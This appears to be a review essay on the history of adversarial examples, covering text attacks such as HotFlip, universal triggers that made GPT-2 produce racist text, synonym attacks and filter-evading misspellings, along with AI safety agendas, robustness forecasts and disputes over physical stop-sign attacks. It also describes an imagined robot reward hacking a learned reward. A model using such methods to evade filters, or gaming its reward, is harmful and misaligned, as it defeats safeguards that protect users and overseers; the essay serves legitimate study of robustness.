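Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, instead allowed altered word vectors that matched no actual word. They trained a text classifier to keep its predictions steady when the vectors moved slightly in the most damaging direction. No real attacker could make such a change, so they claimed no gain in security and wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". Their aim was accuracy, and on IMDB, a standard set of film reviews, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91%, which equalled the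 best known result. The best version penalised the model for any change in its prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct, so it could also learn from reviews without labels. Random changes to the vectors helped less. Adversarial training improved accuracy here, whereas for image models greater robustness usually meant somewhat lower accuracy.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found an efficient way to search among valid inputs only. To replace a word that has vector a with one that has vector b, the attacker estimates the effect on the loss as

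change in loss ≈ (b − a) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's vector. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the formula for single characters, each represented by a list of zeros with one 1 in it, but the calculation for word vectors is equivalent.

Suppose a toy sentiment classifier gives each word a vector of two numbers, with "good" at (1, 0) and "film" at (−0.5, 0). It adds up the vectors in a review, then doubles the first number of the total and adds the second to get a score s. It labels the review positive if s is above zero, and it assigns "positive" the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For "good film" the total is (0.5, 0), so s = 1 and p = 0.73. The correct label is "positive", so the loss is −ln p = 0.31.

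The gradient with respect to either word's vector is −(1 − p) × (2, 1), or (−0.538, −0.269), so lowering both numbers raises the loss. A step of length 0.5 from "good" in this direction ends at (0.55, −0.22), which is not the vector of any word. The attacker therefore applies the formula to actual words. For "fine", at (0.6, −0.4), the difference from "good" is (−0.4, −0.4), and the estimate is 0.4 × 0.538 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.32.

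| Replacement for "good" | Vector | Estimated change in loss | Actual change | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.2, 0.3) | −0.19 | −0.15 | positive |
| fine | (0.6, −0.4) | +0.32 | +0.48 | negative |
| bad | (−1, 0.2) | +1.02 | +2.55 | negative |

The estimates rank the three words correctly, but their sizes are wrong because the formula treats the loss as a straight line when it is a curve. In a deep network even the ranking can be wrong, so attackers usually test the best few candidates on the model itself. Using a single gradient to estimate the effect of every swap is faster than trying each one, which would take about 200,000 runs of the model for a 20-word review and a vocabulary of 10,000.

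"Bad" raises the loss most but doesn't help the attacker, because "bad film" is a negative review and the classifier labels it correctly. Only "fine" gives an adversarial example. Ebrahimi and colleagues made the same point about "good" and "bad", and allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech, neither was a function word such as "the", and their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. In the toy example, "fine" passes at 0.83 and "bad" fails at −0.98. In real models, though, the vectors of words with opposite meanings can be close together. Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in their ordinary model, presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences.

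Under these conditions HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial film reviews, 2% of those that the classifier had labelled correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples posed less of a threat to models that process whole words. Against a news classifier that processes text letter by letter, however, the attack succeeded on 98% of articles, typically by changing about 4% of the characters. The misspellings hardly affected human readers, whose accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Adversarial training on misspelled articles reduced the attack's success rate to 69%, which they still considered unacceptable. Training on altered vectors, as Miyato and colleagues had done, reduced it only to 87%. The discreteness of text was therefore not much of a barrier in itself, but it was hard for an attacker to swap whole words while preserving the meaning.

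### Sentences that distract

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided that difficulty by adding text instead of changing the original words. They used SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They ended the paragraph with a new sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. If the question was which ABC division handled domestic television distribution, the new sentence would be about an NBC division that handled foreign distribution. A rule-based program wrote these sentences, and paid workers corrected the grammar and removed any that contradicted the right answer.

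Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the right answer, with 100 for a perfect match. The attacker could try up to five sentences on the model and keep the most damaging. A single sentence chosen at random, with no access to the model, still brought the average down to about 47, while human scores on that version fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. For four of the models, Jia and Liang also searched for ten-word strings of gibberish, which cut the average from 75.7 to 6.7. These strings transferred poorly between models, and those that reduced one model's score to 4.8 left the other three between 46 and 61.

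Jia and Liang pointed out that this weakness was almost the opposite of the one in image classifiers, which are oversensitive and change their answers in response to meaningless changes in the input. The reading models were "overly stable" because they treated a sentence as relevant even when a changed name or date had made it irrelevant. In 96.6% of the failures Jia and Liang examined, the model took its answer from the added sentence.

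Retraining helped only against the exact attack used in training. A model retrained on paragraphs with added sentences improved its score on the original attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 it scored without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. Image defences had failed in much the same way against adaptive attacks.

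They concluded that existing systems did well on standard tests by matching superficial patterns and probably lacked "true language understanding". They drew no conclusion about security, and mentioned resistance to attackers as a separate goal for tasks such as spam detection. Their paper is therefore strong evidence that text models were fragile, but much weaker evidence that anyone in 2017 expected people to attack them.

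### One trigger for every input

Most of these attacks needed a new computation for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for universal triggers instead. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language.) They had security in mind, since anybody could copy and use such a string without expertise or access to the model. If t is the trigger, x an ordinary input and ỹ the output that the attacker wants, the problem is to

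minimise over t: the average over x of L(f(t; x), ỹ)

where f(t; x) is the model's output when the trigger stands in front of the input. The search starts from a meaningless string such as "the the the". It computes the average gradient over a batch of inputs, uses the HotFlip estimate to list promising replacements for each word, and keeps those that bring the loss down most when tried. The sign is reversed from the toy example, because the attacker now wants a low loss for the chosen output. Wallace and colleagues also tried a version of projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, and found that it converged more slowly.

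They tested triggers on several kinds of task. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Putting one common English word in front of the second sentence reduced accuracy on the "follows" pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three models, one of which was not used in the search. Contradiction pairs were much harder to disrupt. On SQuAD, the triggers contained a false answer chosen by the attacker. The model under attack gave exactly that answer to between 44% and 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions, and to 32% of "why" questions. The "why" trigger succeeded more often, on 50% of questions, against a model it had not been designed for.

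Much of this success came from flaws in the training data. In the inference data set, certain words in the second sentence were strongly associated with one label, and the models had learned the association. Inserting the most strongly associated words, with no search, cut one model's accuracy on "follows" pairs to below 4%. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that models learn patterns that do predict the label but that people would not use. The near-total failure on inference is therefore stronger evidence about that data set than about language models in general. The question-answering models had a different weakness. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its first word, such as "when?", the triggers worked at least 96% of the time, so the models were largely picking any phrase of the right type.

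GPT-2's output has no correct label, and a fluent model will continue whatever the user writes, so no trigger could force one exact output for every input. Wallace and colleagues instead wrote thirty racist sentences and searched for a trigger that made similar text likely. They found a nonsensical string of six word fragments. When the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, was given this trigger, 63 of its 100 samples were explicitly racist. The one word in the trigger that named a racial group led to only 2% when used alone. The trigger also worked on a model about three times as large, with 58% of samples explicitly racist.

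Of the experiments on text in these years, Wallace and colleagues' trigger attack on GPT-2 most resembles the optimised attacks on chat models that began in 2023. One large difference is that nobody had trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, so the trigger did not have to overcome a safeguard. They concluded that triggers "expose new vulnerabilities for NLP", and asked who would be responsible when a model produced vile text from apparently harmless input. They suggested looking for grammatical triggers next. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) described triggers that looked natural to people and were therefore harder to detect, but they were used only against classifiers.

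### Synonyms, and whether the meaning survives

By 2019 many researchers were adapting BERT, a language model that Google had trained to fill in missing words, to tasks such as classification. It looked more robust than older models. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) tested it with TextFooler, an attack that uses only the model's predictions and its confidence in them. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find which matter most to the prediction. Starting with the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. It discards candidates that are the wrong part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to an automatic measure of similarity. It then replaces words one at a time, stopping when the label changes.

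Jin and colleagues' attack lowered BERT's accuracy on five classification tasks from between 86% and 98% to between 7% and 19%. It replaced between 6% and 22% of the words and needed from 166 to about 4,400 queries for an average text, depending on its length. In one example, an older network relabeled a negative review as positive after edits that included changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances". Human judges gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time. Jin and colleagues concluded that BERT only appeared robust, but also noted that more accurate models were generally harder to attack. They acknowledged that some substitutions were bad, such as replacing "kid" with "girl" in an inference task, which can change the correct answer.

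Morris, Lifland and colleagues showed in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that bad substitutions were common. In one case, TextFooler changed praise for a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the new version as negative, and a human reader might agree. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the synonym attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the other attack's. Jin and colleagues had got better ratings partly because they asked whether two sentences were similar, and people may call sentences similar when only a few words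 differ, even if those words change the meaning.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed on average that the meaning survived, and added the grammar checker. The attack's success against BERT collapsed:

| Task | TextFooler's success | Success with stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
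| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference from image captions (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference from mixed sources (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

A much slower search under the same rules, with over 160 times as many queries, raised the success rate on one-sentence reviews only from 10.6% to 12.0%, so a weak search does not explain the fall. Morris and colleagues concluded that when only changes that preserve meaning and grammar count, "NLP models are relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks", but wrote that it remained to be seen how BERT would cope with full paraphrases. Their thresholds probably also rejected some valid attacks, so the true share of vulnerable texts may be higher than the table shows. Even a 5% failure rate means many failures for a filter that handles millions of messages.

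*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also cast doubt on the quality of the examples. It compared several attacks and found that most fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the original label. This mainly shows that the very high success rates for synonym attacks were inflated. The criticism applies less to Jia and Liang, who had checked 100 of their successful attacks by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for an answer to the question. It does not apply to the GPT-2 result, where there was no original meaning to preserve.

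Evidence on defence was just as mixed. In Jin and colleagues' test on film reviews, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.5% to 18.7%. But Morris and colleagues found no significant gain from adversarial training, and the paper that introduced the 2018 synonym attack found none against that attack.

### Does the attacker need to hide?

Both the researchers who built the synonym attacks and their critics assumed that an attack on text should escape a reader's notice. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), argued that attacks using invalid words or syntax errors were unlikely to work against a real system, because people and grammar checkers would spot them. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) had already provided some evidence against this. It described how slight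 alterations to abusive phrases gave them very low toxicity scores on a service that Google had just released, while the abuse remained easy to read.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, rejected the assumption that changes to the text must be hard to notice. Someone who posts abuse online wants to get past the filter and have the victim understand the message, even if everyone can see that the spelling is odd. They therefore treated fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries as primary goals, and small changes and fluent text as secondary ones. They allowed that fluency matters more for spam and fake news, which have to persuade. They also objected that most published attacks relied on the model's confidence scores or its gradient, when a real user sees only whether a post goes through. Their other objection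 was that researchers had tested attacks on film reviews instead of security tasks.

Their own attack, ROCKET, used tricks that need no expertise, such as putting a space inside a word, swapping two letters, or adding harmless words at the end. On abusive tweets it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per text, compared with 10.4% and 78 queries for TextFooler. An older misspelling attack did better on the same tweets, at 85.4%. BERT-Attack, a more elaborate method, did slightly better than ROCKET on product reviews and sensitive emails but used about seven times as many queries. No method succeeded more than 2.2% of the time against a spam filter, or more than 7.2% against a detector of unreliable news. These results support the claim that crude attacks can compete with sophisticated ones, but not that every text classifier is easy to fool.

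Chen and colleagues concluded that most work on text attacks claimed to reveal security problems but had not studied the conditions under which real attackers operate. They also wrote that "everyone can be an attacker in reality". They posted the paper in October 2022, six weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Their attacker still starts with a fixed message and faces a filter that either passes or blocks it. Other researchers had already begun to provoke dialogue systems by hand, with no original message to disguise.

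## Which research agendas and forecasts treated robustness as unsolved?

None of the best-known AI safety research agendas between 2016 and 2021 treated adversarial examples as solved, but they differed over who the attacker was. In 2016, the attacker was the AI system itself, exploiting flaws in its own reward. By 2021, attackers also included malware writers and people getting copyrighted images past a filter. One agenda described users who get bomb-making instructions out of a model by careful prompting, though not in its section on attackers.

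### The system as its own attacker

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Adversarial examples are not one of the five, but they come up in two short passages about reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designer didn't want. In the running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes.

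A designer cannot write a formula for an abstract goal such as a pleasant office, and so may have to train a neural network to judge the result and set the reward. Like any neural network, it can have adversarial examples. The robot searches for whatever earns the most reward, so it may find a situation that the network rates very highly and a person would not. Without anyone planning an attack, the robot carries out much the same search as an attacker altering a photograph.

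Amodei and colleagues suggested borrowing defences such as adversarial training, but noted that these would solve only part of the problem because reward hacking has many other causes. They also proposed an adversarial reward function, a second system that looks for situations the robot rates highly and a person rates low. The argument later became relevant to chat models, which developers often train against a learned score that stands in for human approval. However, it concerns what can go wrong during training, not what a user might type afterwards.

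Human attackers appear only in a list of neighbouring fields, under the question "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?" A footnote there distinguishes security, where a criminal fools somebody else's face recognition system, from abuse, where a criminal trains their own hacking system. A jailbreak falls between the two, since the user attacks somebody else's system to misuse it.

The paper uses a language model as an example of a system that encounters unfamiliar data. The model might produce offensive text while confidently treating it as harmless, but nobody in the example is trying to provoke it. Amodei and colleagues also thought that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". They left security out on purpose and wrote that they strongly supported work on it, so the few lines on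 attackers do not show that they thought attacks unimportant.

### A problem for the short term

Eight months later, in a February 2017 post for OpenAI, Goodfellow, Papernot and four co-authors called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. They argued that even simple algorithms already behaved in ways nobody had intended, though people usually associated AI safety with controlling systems far more intelligent than their designers.

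The sentence that used the phrase "short term" also described the problem as hard enough to need a serious research effort, which suggests that OpenAI was not forecasting a quick solution. Only two defences, adversarial training and defensive distillation, had helped significantly, and an attacker with more computing power could easily break both. Defensive distillation trains a network to reproduce the probabilities that an earlier network gave for each label, instead of the bare labels. This smooths the network's output in the directions that attackers usually try. OpenAI found that both methods worked partly by accidentally hiding the gradient, and adversarial examples made for another model often still succeeded.

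The post attributed the slow progress partly to a lack of theory. Mathematicians could say little about the optimisation problem of finding the worst input, so nobody could prove that a defence ruled out a whole set of attacks. A secure model also has to produce a good output for every possible input, which is at least as demanding for a program that accepts any text. The post's examples, however, were stop signs, a photograph of a washer that a classifier labelled a safe, and agents playing video games.

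In 2018 Ortega and Maini made robustness one of three branches of AI safety, alongside specification (giving the system the right goal) and assurance (understanding the system and keeping control of it). Robustness covered much more than attacks. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it has never encountered one and doesn't know that vases are fragile.

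### One mistake is enough

Robust accuracy, the usual measure of a defence, assumes that the attacker starts from randomly chosen images. Goodfellow (2019) pointed out in *A Research Agenda* that a real attacker can often choose the starting point and can reuse it.

Suppose a classifier gets a share r of ordinary images wrong, and the attacker may submit m images. The attacker sends ordinary images until one fails, which takes 1/r attempts on average, and from then on sends only that image. Goodfellow put the error rate under this attack at

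(m − 1/r) / m

For a CIFAR-10 classifier with r = 0.02 and m = 10,000, the attacker needs about 50 images to find a mistake and then causes an error with each of the remaining 9,950, without altering any pixels. A classifier that is 98% accurate is therefore wrong more than 99% of the time under this attack.

Goodfellow also used the formula to work out how accurate a classifier would have to be to keep its error rate under attack down to 5%. He got roughly one mistake in 10,000 images. That figure is too lenient, because the formula uses the average waiting time and ignores luck. Some attackers find a mistake early and can then exploit it for a long time. The chance that the attacker has found a mistake by attempt j is 1 − (1 − r)^j, and the expected error rate is the average of this over all m attempts. For small r, that is very nearly

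1 − (1 − e^(−rm)) / (rm)

If the classifier made one mistake in 10,000 images, rm would equal 1 and it would be wrong 37% of the time. To lower that to 5%, it could make only about one mistake in 97,000 images. The correction strengthens Goodfellow's case, because he already thought that for many tasks even the best possible classifier would make more than one mistake in 10,000.

Gilmer and colleagues had described this attack the year before and recommended building models that make fewer errors. Goodfellow replied that this wouldn't be enough, because an attacker with enough time can make any fixed model that has any errors fail almost every time. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because it generally leaves the error rate on ordinary images unchanged or raises it slightly. A model that picks its answers at random from fixed probabilities is also vulnerable. The attacker needs only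 one image for which the right label isn't the model's most likely answer, and the model will get that image wrong at least half the time.

Goodfellow proposed models that keep changing after release, so that an attack found today may not work tomorrow. This was a research direction, not a working defence. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before release because further training can ruin it, and he acknowledged that nobody could yet check in advance that continued training would be safe.

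How much the attack matters depends on what the attacker stands to lose from a failed attempt. Someone who tries one pair of patterned glasses after another to get past a guard and a face recognition camera risks arrest. But someone who wants a fake image to pass a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts, and only one needs to succeed. The version that passes then looks more credible than it would have without a detector. Neither case involves a language model, but with hindsight a person looking for a jailbreak is in the uploader's position, because they lose little by failing and anybody can copy an attempt that works.

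### Malware, copyright and careful prompts

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) revised the 2016 list, which Schulman and Steinhardt had helped to write. It made robustness one of four main problems, alongside monitoring, alignment and the safety of the institutions and computer systems around a model. A separate section on human attackers described defences as "struggling to keep pace with attacks".

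Hendrycks and colleagues noted that most research dealt with small changes within an Lp bound. They urged researchers to also study attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not anticipated. For example, a malicious program only has to get past the detector, so it doesn't need to resemble any particular harmless program, and someone can rotate a copyrighted image to get it past a filter. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested comparing the views of several cameras, since an attack may not fool all of them consistently. Much as Goodfellow had, they proposed building defences that adapt during use.

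They were more hopeful about systems whose developers keep the weights private. If attackers can only send inputs and see outputs, developers may in practice be able to stop those who send few or no queries. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in roughly this way at the time, although the section on attackers does not mention language models.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss language models under monitoring instead, in a passage on abilities that developers don't know their models have. GPT-3 had learned some arithmetic without anyone setting out to teach it. They wrote that future models may "when prompted carefully" make it easy to produce harmful or illegal content, such as instructions for building bombs and suggestions for evading the law. People later used similar requests to test jailbreaks.

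As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed searching models for dangerous abilities, then keeping models from acquiring them or training models to forget them. They warned that it may be hard to tell whether an ability is gone or only harder to see. The warning fits chat models well, because a model that has learned to refuse a question may still be able to answer it. But they described the attacker and the harmful output in separate parts of the paper, and did not link this passage to adversarial examples. In their account, the person prompting the model has no refusal to overcome.

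In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues raised a stronger version of a worry about rewards that had filled a few sentences in 2016. They recommended that developers make learned reward functions robust to adversarial examples and test them regularly for loopholes, because training another network to maximise such a reward pushes that network towards finding the reward function's errors.

### One model behind many products

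Researchers at Stanford published a report in August 2021, revised in 2022, on what they called foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Florian Tramèr, who had led the 2020 study that broke thirteen defences, wrote the section on security with Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li. They expected many applications to depend on a foundation model, as programs depend on a computer's operating system, so the model could become a single point of failure.

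Suppose one company adapts a foundation model to filter spam and another adapts the same model to sort medical records. Both products rely on the shared model's way of turning text into numbers, so an attacker who finds an input that the model represents badly may be able to fool both products with it. Separately trained models would share fewer weaknesses. Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li cited the GPT-2 trigger as a warning but slightly overstated its effect. They wrote that it could make the model output a predefined piece of text, whereas Wallace and colleagues had only made racist text in general more likely.

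Poisoned training data could spread in the same way. In one experiment on models that match images with text, an attacker could plant a targeted error by changing as few as two of three million training examples. If the shared model's weights are public, someone copying an application only has to work out what its developer added.

Dependence on a single model could also help defenders. An operating system attracts attackers, but its maker can spend far more on security than the developer of any one application. Some evidence suggested that a robust model stays robust when developers adapt it to a new task, so one well-defended model might protect every product built on it.

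Tramèr and his co-authors did not know whether size would produce such a model. Robust training seemed to need far more data than ordinary training, though unlabelled data might be enough, and in some settings it also needed more parameters. Foundation models had more of both than earlier systems. Even so, the three reported little improvement so far against worst-case attacks, citing two sources, one of them the GPT-2 trigger experiment. That experiment had compared only two sizes of model and found that the trigger worked almost as well on the larger one, so it was weak evidence either way about the effect of scale. In December 2023, *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), from the safety research organisation FAR AI, still listed the effect of model size on robustness as an open question, and by then it mentioned jailbreaks by name.

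Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li were more hopeful about security against attackers with few queries or little computing power. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, coped unusually well with unfamiliar pictures that nobody had designed to fool it. It matched an ordinary network's 76% accuracy on ImageNet and beat it by 35 percentage points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The three researchers thought this sort of robustness might improve security against limited attackers, even if somebody with full access to the model could still break it. The idea is plausible because an attacker who cannot compute the worst input has to settle for odd inputs that are easy to find. But CLIP also failed on some very easy inputs, including one that took no computing to make. When someone stuck a label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

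The Stanford report, like the 2016 and 2021 agendas, discussed misuse separately from adversarial examples. Its example of misuse was face recognition, which OpenAI's documentation ruled out as a use of CLIP but which CLIP could do without any adversarial attack. Once chat models began refusing some requests, people who wanted to misuse them had a reason to attack them.

### Forecasts for 2022

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best result on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The others were MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions from school to professional level; and Something Something v2, a video recognition task.

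| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt called this "somewhat worrying", since it suggested that abilities were improving quickly and safety slowly.

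The CIFAR-10 result was only 3.8 points below the forecast and within the range that forecasters had thought reasonably possible, whereas the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range to which they had given a 90% chance. The MATH result also depended on lucky timing, because the system that scored 50.3% came out on the day of the deadline and the previous best was about 7%. Had it come out a day later, MATH would have fallen short of its forecast too. The MMLU result still supports Steinhardt's reading, but so few benchmarks over a single year are weak evidence of a general pattern.

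It is weaker still as evidence of what adversarial-examples researchers expected, because the 60 to 70 participants were forecasters recruited through Hypermind, not a sample of that field. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question, and the platform limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions. Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters on the tests of ability, but he had no recorded predictions to check this against. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored only the forecasts for MATH and MMLU, which he considered the most notable of the four benchmarks. By then, the best MATH result had risen to 69.6%.

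Over a longer period, robustness had improved steadily. Mądry's network scored 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and the best result rose by about 20 points in five years, or four points a year. Accuracy on MATH rose by more than 43 points between August 2021 and June 2022. Points on different tests are not strictly comparable, and researchers' attacks on CIFAR-10 models also changed, but the difference in pace is large.

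CIFAR-10 is one of the simplest settings for studying robustness, because it has only ten labels and the attacker is limited to one known kind of change. After five years of work, the best network still misclassified a third of the images under attack. This is good evidence that nobody had found a general defence, and it would have been surprising if one had existed for language models while this simpler problem remained unsolved.

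The test does not measure how often language models fail. It is harsher than real use in giving the attacker full access to the weights, which users of a commercial chat model normally lack. But it is much gentler in allowing only small changes to pictures chosen by somebody else, while a chat user may write anything. Under Goodfellow's repeated attack, the 66.6% accuracy would fall to zero, because an attacker could keep submitting one picture from the third that fail. The leading CIFAR-10 networks were also trained specifically against small changes to pixels. Their progress shows how far that training can go on small photographs, but gives little indication of whether a larger language model, or one trained to refuse requests, would be harder to fool.

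## Why did sceptics think small-perturbation attacks were irrelevant to deployed systems?

From 2017, several researchers questioned whether anyone would attack a real product by making tiny changes to a picture that somebody else had chosen. Some of them had helped found the field, and few thought machine learning systems were safe.

Sceptics made three independent claims that people often merge. One was that Lp bounds describe the wrong attacker, because real attackers can make large, obvious changes. Another was that adversarial examples are an unsolved research problem but not yet a practical threat. Some also argued that real attackers have easier methods, so companies sensibly put their effort elsewhere.

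### The stop sign and the turtle

The first dispute was about whether small changes to an image still work in the physical world. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, pointed out that a car's camera captures a road sign from many distances and angles, whereas earlier experiments had photographed printed pictures from close up. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in images, then printed the altered signs and photographed the printouts.

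From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. From 1.5 metres the figures were 28% and 27%, so the alterations made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues also fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest. Lu and colleagues suggested that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames.

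Their title claimed more than their evidence supported. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs, so a car could hardly have relied on it. One attack, aimed at a separate sign classifier, worked better from further away. More importantly, they had not looked for a pattern that would work from many distances, so they had not tested their claim against an attacker who was trying to beat it. Lu and colleagues knew this and ended by asking whether anyone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

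OpenAI answered within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) conceded that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, giving the example of a cat picture that stopped fooling a classifier when enlarged by 0.2%. But it also presented images that fooled the classifier reliably at many scales and angles. Papernot had told Quartz that a more sophisticated attacker would probably use a pattern made to work at different angles.

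Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, explained the method and extended it to solid objects. An ordinary attack looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Theirs looks for an image x′ that the classifier gets wrong on average over many random changes of view, each written as a function t that turns, shrinks, darkens or blurs the image:

maximise over x′: the average over t of [ log P(ỹ | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

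ỹ is the label the attacker wants, P is the probability the classifier gives it, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. For a solid object, x′ is the pattern on its surface, and t includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. The researchers also added random colour errors to allow for printing.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a standard ImageNet classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and recognised a turtle twice. It labelled a printed baseball "espresso" 59 times and got it right 10 times. With errors this consistent, a majority vote over frames would pick the wrong label.

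Athalye and colleagues had answered the question that Lu and colleagues asked, but they claimed more than their experiment showed when they wrote that they had shown conclusively that adversarial examples are "a practical concern in real-world systems". They had full access to a public classifier that was not part of any product, and it only had to label an object already in front of it. A car needs a detector, which first has to locate the objects in the scene.

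In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues at Illinois examined altered stop signs made by Ivan Evtimov and others. The signs had fooled a classifier that was given images cropped to the sign, but two standard detectors shown the whole scene found them without difficulty. The group wrote that October that there was no evidence that patterns able to fool a detector existed.

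Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves reported patterns that fooled two detectors when added to video, but only by changing the sign a great deal (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). They printed three of the altered signs. Two rarely worked on the road. The third, which had the most extreme pattern, worked better, though they thought the trees behind it might have helped. By April 2018, *ShapeShifter* (2018) had fooled a detector with changes that a person would notice, and in July *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers that made detectors ignore a stop sign.

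The sceptics were wrong to doubt that such objects could exist, but right that subtle changes do not survive well in the physical world. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) later found similarly mixed results for commercial systems: published attacks worked every time against certain functions of some systems, but much less often than expected overall. One likely reason was that many of these systems store the locations of signs they have detected.

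### Five kinds of attacker

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that whether a subtly altered stop sign works matters less if nobody would choose to make one. Their paper named the "perturbation defense" literature. The criticism came from inside the field, as one of the paper's five authors was Goodfellow, who had worked on adversarial examples since 2013.

They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have over the input:

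| Kind of input | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Gets a starting input and must change it invisibly | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Gets a starting input and must keep its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | May submit anything that looks genuine to a person | Getting past face recognition at a guarded entrance |
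| Content-constrained input | May submit anything that delivers a particular kind of content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | May submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

Sceptics argued that real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the video oddly or add a thick border, because viewers want to see the match and will put up with the changes. A spammer can write a new message instead of altering an existing one. A banned person trying to get through a guarded entrance can wear any disguise that leaves the face visible and does not alarm the guards.

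Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker's only sensible option was to make invisible changes, and found none. Invisible changes often help, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make them can make a more obvious change or start from a different input. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a small Lp bound.

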